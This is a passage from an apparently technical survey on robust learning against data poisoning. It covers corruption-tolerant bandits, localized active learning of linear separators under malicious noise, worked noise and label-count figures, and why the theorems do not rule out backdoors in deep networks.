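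Later papers deal with the opponent who acts second. Liu and Lai's defence against swapped choices keeps the loss to the order of $\log T$ or the opponent's total budget, whichever is larger, but the learner must know an upper limit on that budget. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies options whose expected rewards depend linearly on their features. Its opponent sees the learner's choice and the clean reward before changing what the learner observes, and the true relation between features and rewards may vary from round to round. Other researchers have extended corruption tolerance to new kinds of choice, such as ranking items in a list (*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, 2025).

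### Finding a boundary when some examples are hostile

Bandit theory treats each source as a single option with an average quality and does not model the individual examples the source provides. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, studied an active learner that picks examples to label while an opponent controls a fraction $\eta$ of the examples.

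The learner is trying to find a flat boundary between two classes, like the one in the support vector machine experiments. Each example it receives is genuine with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise, the opponent creates the example and chooses the label the learner will get if it asks for one. The opponent has unlimited computing power and knows everything the learner has done so far. This setting is harsher than a clean-label attack.

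No algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $\varepsilon$ for every data set if $\eta$ is above $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Suppose two possible boundaries disagree only about a region that holds a share $\varepsilon$ of the genuine data. The opponent puts all its examples in that region with the wrong label. If $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$, both labels appear there equally often, so the learner cannot determine which boundary is right. Solving for $\eta$ gives the limit, which is 0.99 per cent for an error rate of 1 per cent.

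The algorithm starts with a rough boundary, which needs only to be better than random guessing, and repeats these steps:

1. It collects unlabelled examples from a band on either side of the current boundary and ignores the rest.
2. It gives each example in the band a weight between 0 and 1, with low weights for suspicious outliers.
3. It draws examples at random according to these weights and asks for their labels.
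4. It fits a new boundary to the labelled examples, without moving far from the old one.
5. It narrows the band by a constant factor.

All the boundaries still under consideration classify points far from the current boundary in nearly the same way, so the learner would gain little from labels there. Moderate accuracy is enough inside the band. If the band holds 4 per cent of the data and the new boundary misclassifies a tenth of it, those mistakes add 0.4 percentage points to the overall error. Each round cuts the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

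Like uncertainty sampling, the algorithm prefers examples near the boundary, but it draws from the whole band instead of taking the nearest one. This makes a large difference to an opponent. In the support vector machine experiments, planted examples that made up 0.5 per cent of the pool took every new label. Suppose the opponent controls 0.5 per cent of the examples here too, puts them all in the band, and the band holds 5 per cent of the genuine data. Before any weighting, its share of the band is

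$$\frac{0.005}{0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 9\%,$$

an over-selection of about 18. But if the band shrinks until it holds only 0.5 per cent of the genuine data, half the examples in it belong to the opponent. The learner therefore has to stop narrowing the band before then, and this limits how accurate it can become.

### Outliers inside the band

An example can lie in the band and still be very far from the rest of the data, in a direction parallel to the boundary. A slight turn of the boundary then changes that example's score enormously. The fitting step minimises the hinge loss,

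$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{y\,(w\cdot x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $w\cdot x$ the score and $\tau$ a scale that shrinks with the band. An example exactly on the boundary has a loss of 1. A distant planted example with a score of $200\tau$ on the wrong side has a loss of 201, so it pulls on the boundary far harder than an ordinary example.

To prevent this, the learner calculates how widely the scores of the examples in the band would spread for every boundary close to the current one. It then finds weights that keep this spread within the range expected for genuine data while keeping the total weight high. It does this before requesting any labels, so it can avoid requesting them for some of the worst planted examples.

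Anomaly detectors in the earlier cases risked removing the new kinds of example that the owner wanted to find. The algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that genuine data come from a distribution in a known family, which determines roughly how much spread to expect.

The weights wouldn't stop every attack. Suppose an opponent plants images that all have the average feature vector, a variant of the feature-collision attack that Müller and Böttinger considered. If the owner first centres the data, these images lie at the origin. They score zero for every boundary the learner considers, so they are always in the band and never look like outliers. Their hinge loss is also 1 for every boundary, so they don't affect the fit and can only waste labels. If they make up 1.3 per cent of the pool, as in the CIFAR-10 test, and the band holds 5 per cent of the genuine data,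 they take up about a fifth of the labels. By comparison, the entropy learner in that test used all its labels on planted images.

### How much noise, and how many labels

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, the algorithm reaches an error rate of $\varepsilon$ with high probability if $\eta < c\,\varepsilon$, where $c$ is some positive constant. This bound on $\eta$ is the best possible up to a constant factor, and it doesn't depend on the number of features. But the theorem gives no value for $c$, so an owner who wants 1 per cent error can't tell from it whether the algorithm tolerates an $\eta$ of a tenth of 1 per cent or only a millionth of 1 per cent.

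The number of labels needed grows with a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, compared with at least $1/\varepsilon$ for learners that take labels at random. Reducing the permitted error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent doubles the number of rounds from 7 to 14, while a learner that takes labels at random would need about 100 times as many labels as before.

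The proven number of labels is still large. Each round needs on the order of

$$d\,\ln\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right)\left(d + \ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

labels, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ the round. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, 1 per cent error and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 9 million labels per round if the unstated constant is 1. Awasthi and colleagues credit Steve Hanneke with showing that a more careful analysis requires far fewer. The same calculation with his formula gives about 3,600 labels in total. He made this point about their simpler algorithm, for an opponent who changes only labels.

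The savings also depend on the boundary passing through the centre of the data, so that each class has about half the examples. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves a lower limit on the number of labels needed to learn a boundary that cuts off a small share $p$ of normally distributed data. Intuitively, until the learner knows where the rare class is, only about a share $p$ of its queries find it, whatever strategy it uses. If one connection in 1,000 is an attack, an intrusion detector that starts with no known attacks may need about 1,000 labels to find the first. This holds even without an opponent, so active learning has less advantage to lose when one class is rare.

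*Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) showed that the tolerated noise rate need not shrink with the permitted error. Shen's learner uses the same kind of outlier weights, but only once, and it takes labelled examples as they come instead of choosing them. It also needs a clear gap between the genuine classes, which prevents the opponent from creating the ambiguous region described above. The proven noise rate is $2^{-32}$, about one example in 4.3 billion. Shen made little effort to improve this constant, so the result is important for theory but of little use to an owner who wants to know how many planted examples are safe.

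### Where the assumptions fail

Awasthi and colleagues assume that genuine data follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, which has a single central peak, thin tails, an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. A normal distribution can fit this description, but the two-cloud problem in the earlier support vector machine experiments doesn't, because it has two peaks. Shen allows mixtures of up to 64 log-concave clouds, which is closer to real data, but photographs and web pages come in far more varieties and include many genuine outliers. An owner also has to estimate the spread of genuine data from a pool that may already contain planted examples.

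The proof also requires a flat boundary that separates the genuine data perfectly, and a fitting step that reliably finds nearly the best solution. A one-layer classifier on a frozen feature extractor comes closest to meeting these conditions. A deep network trained as a whole has a curved boundary, and its features change during training, so a band around its boundary lacks the simple geometry the proof uses. Training may also stop at a solution far from the best one, and a large network can memorise individual planted examples without changing its predictions elsewhere.

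The theorems also do not rule out backdoors. They limit the error rate on genuine data, where the opponent's trigger practically never appears. A network could satisfy an error limit of 1 per cent and still give the opponent's chosen label every time the trigger appears, as the networks in the Double-Cross and ALA experiments came close to doing. A useful theorem about backdoors would have to limit errors on inputs that the opponent has altered.

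When data come from the web, the owner doesn't know $\eta$ or $C$. The proof for the boundary learner also assumes that chance decides which examples the opponent gets to write, which is false if someone deletes the most informative genuine examples. Shen mentions later results for a stronger model, nasty noise, in which the opponent can choose which genuine examples to replace. Those results also require a known family of distributions, and they still limit the share of data the opponent can touch. If registering websites or accounts is free, the owner has no obvious way to enforce that limit.
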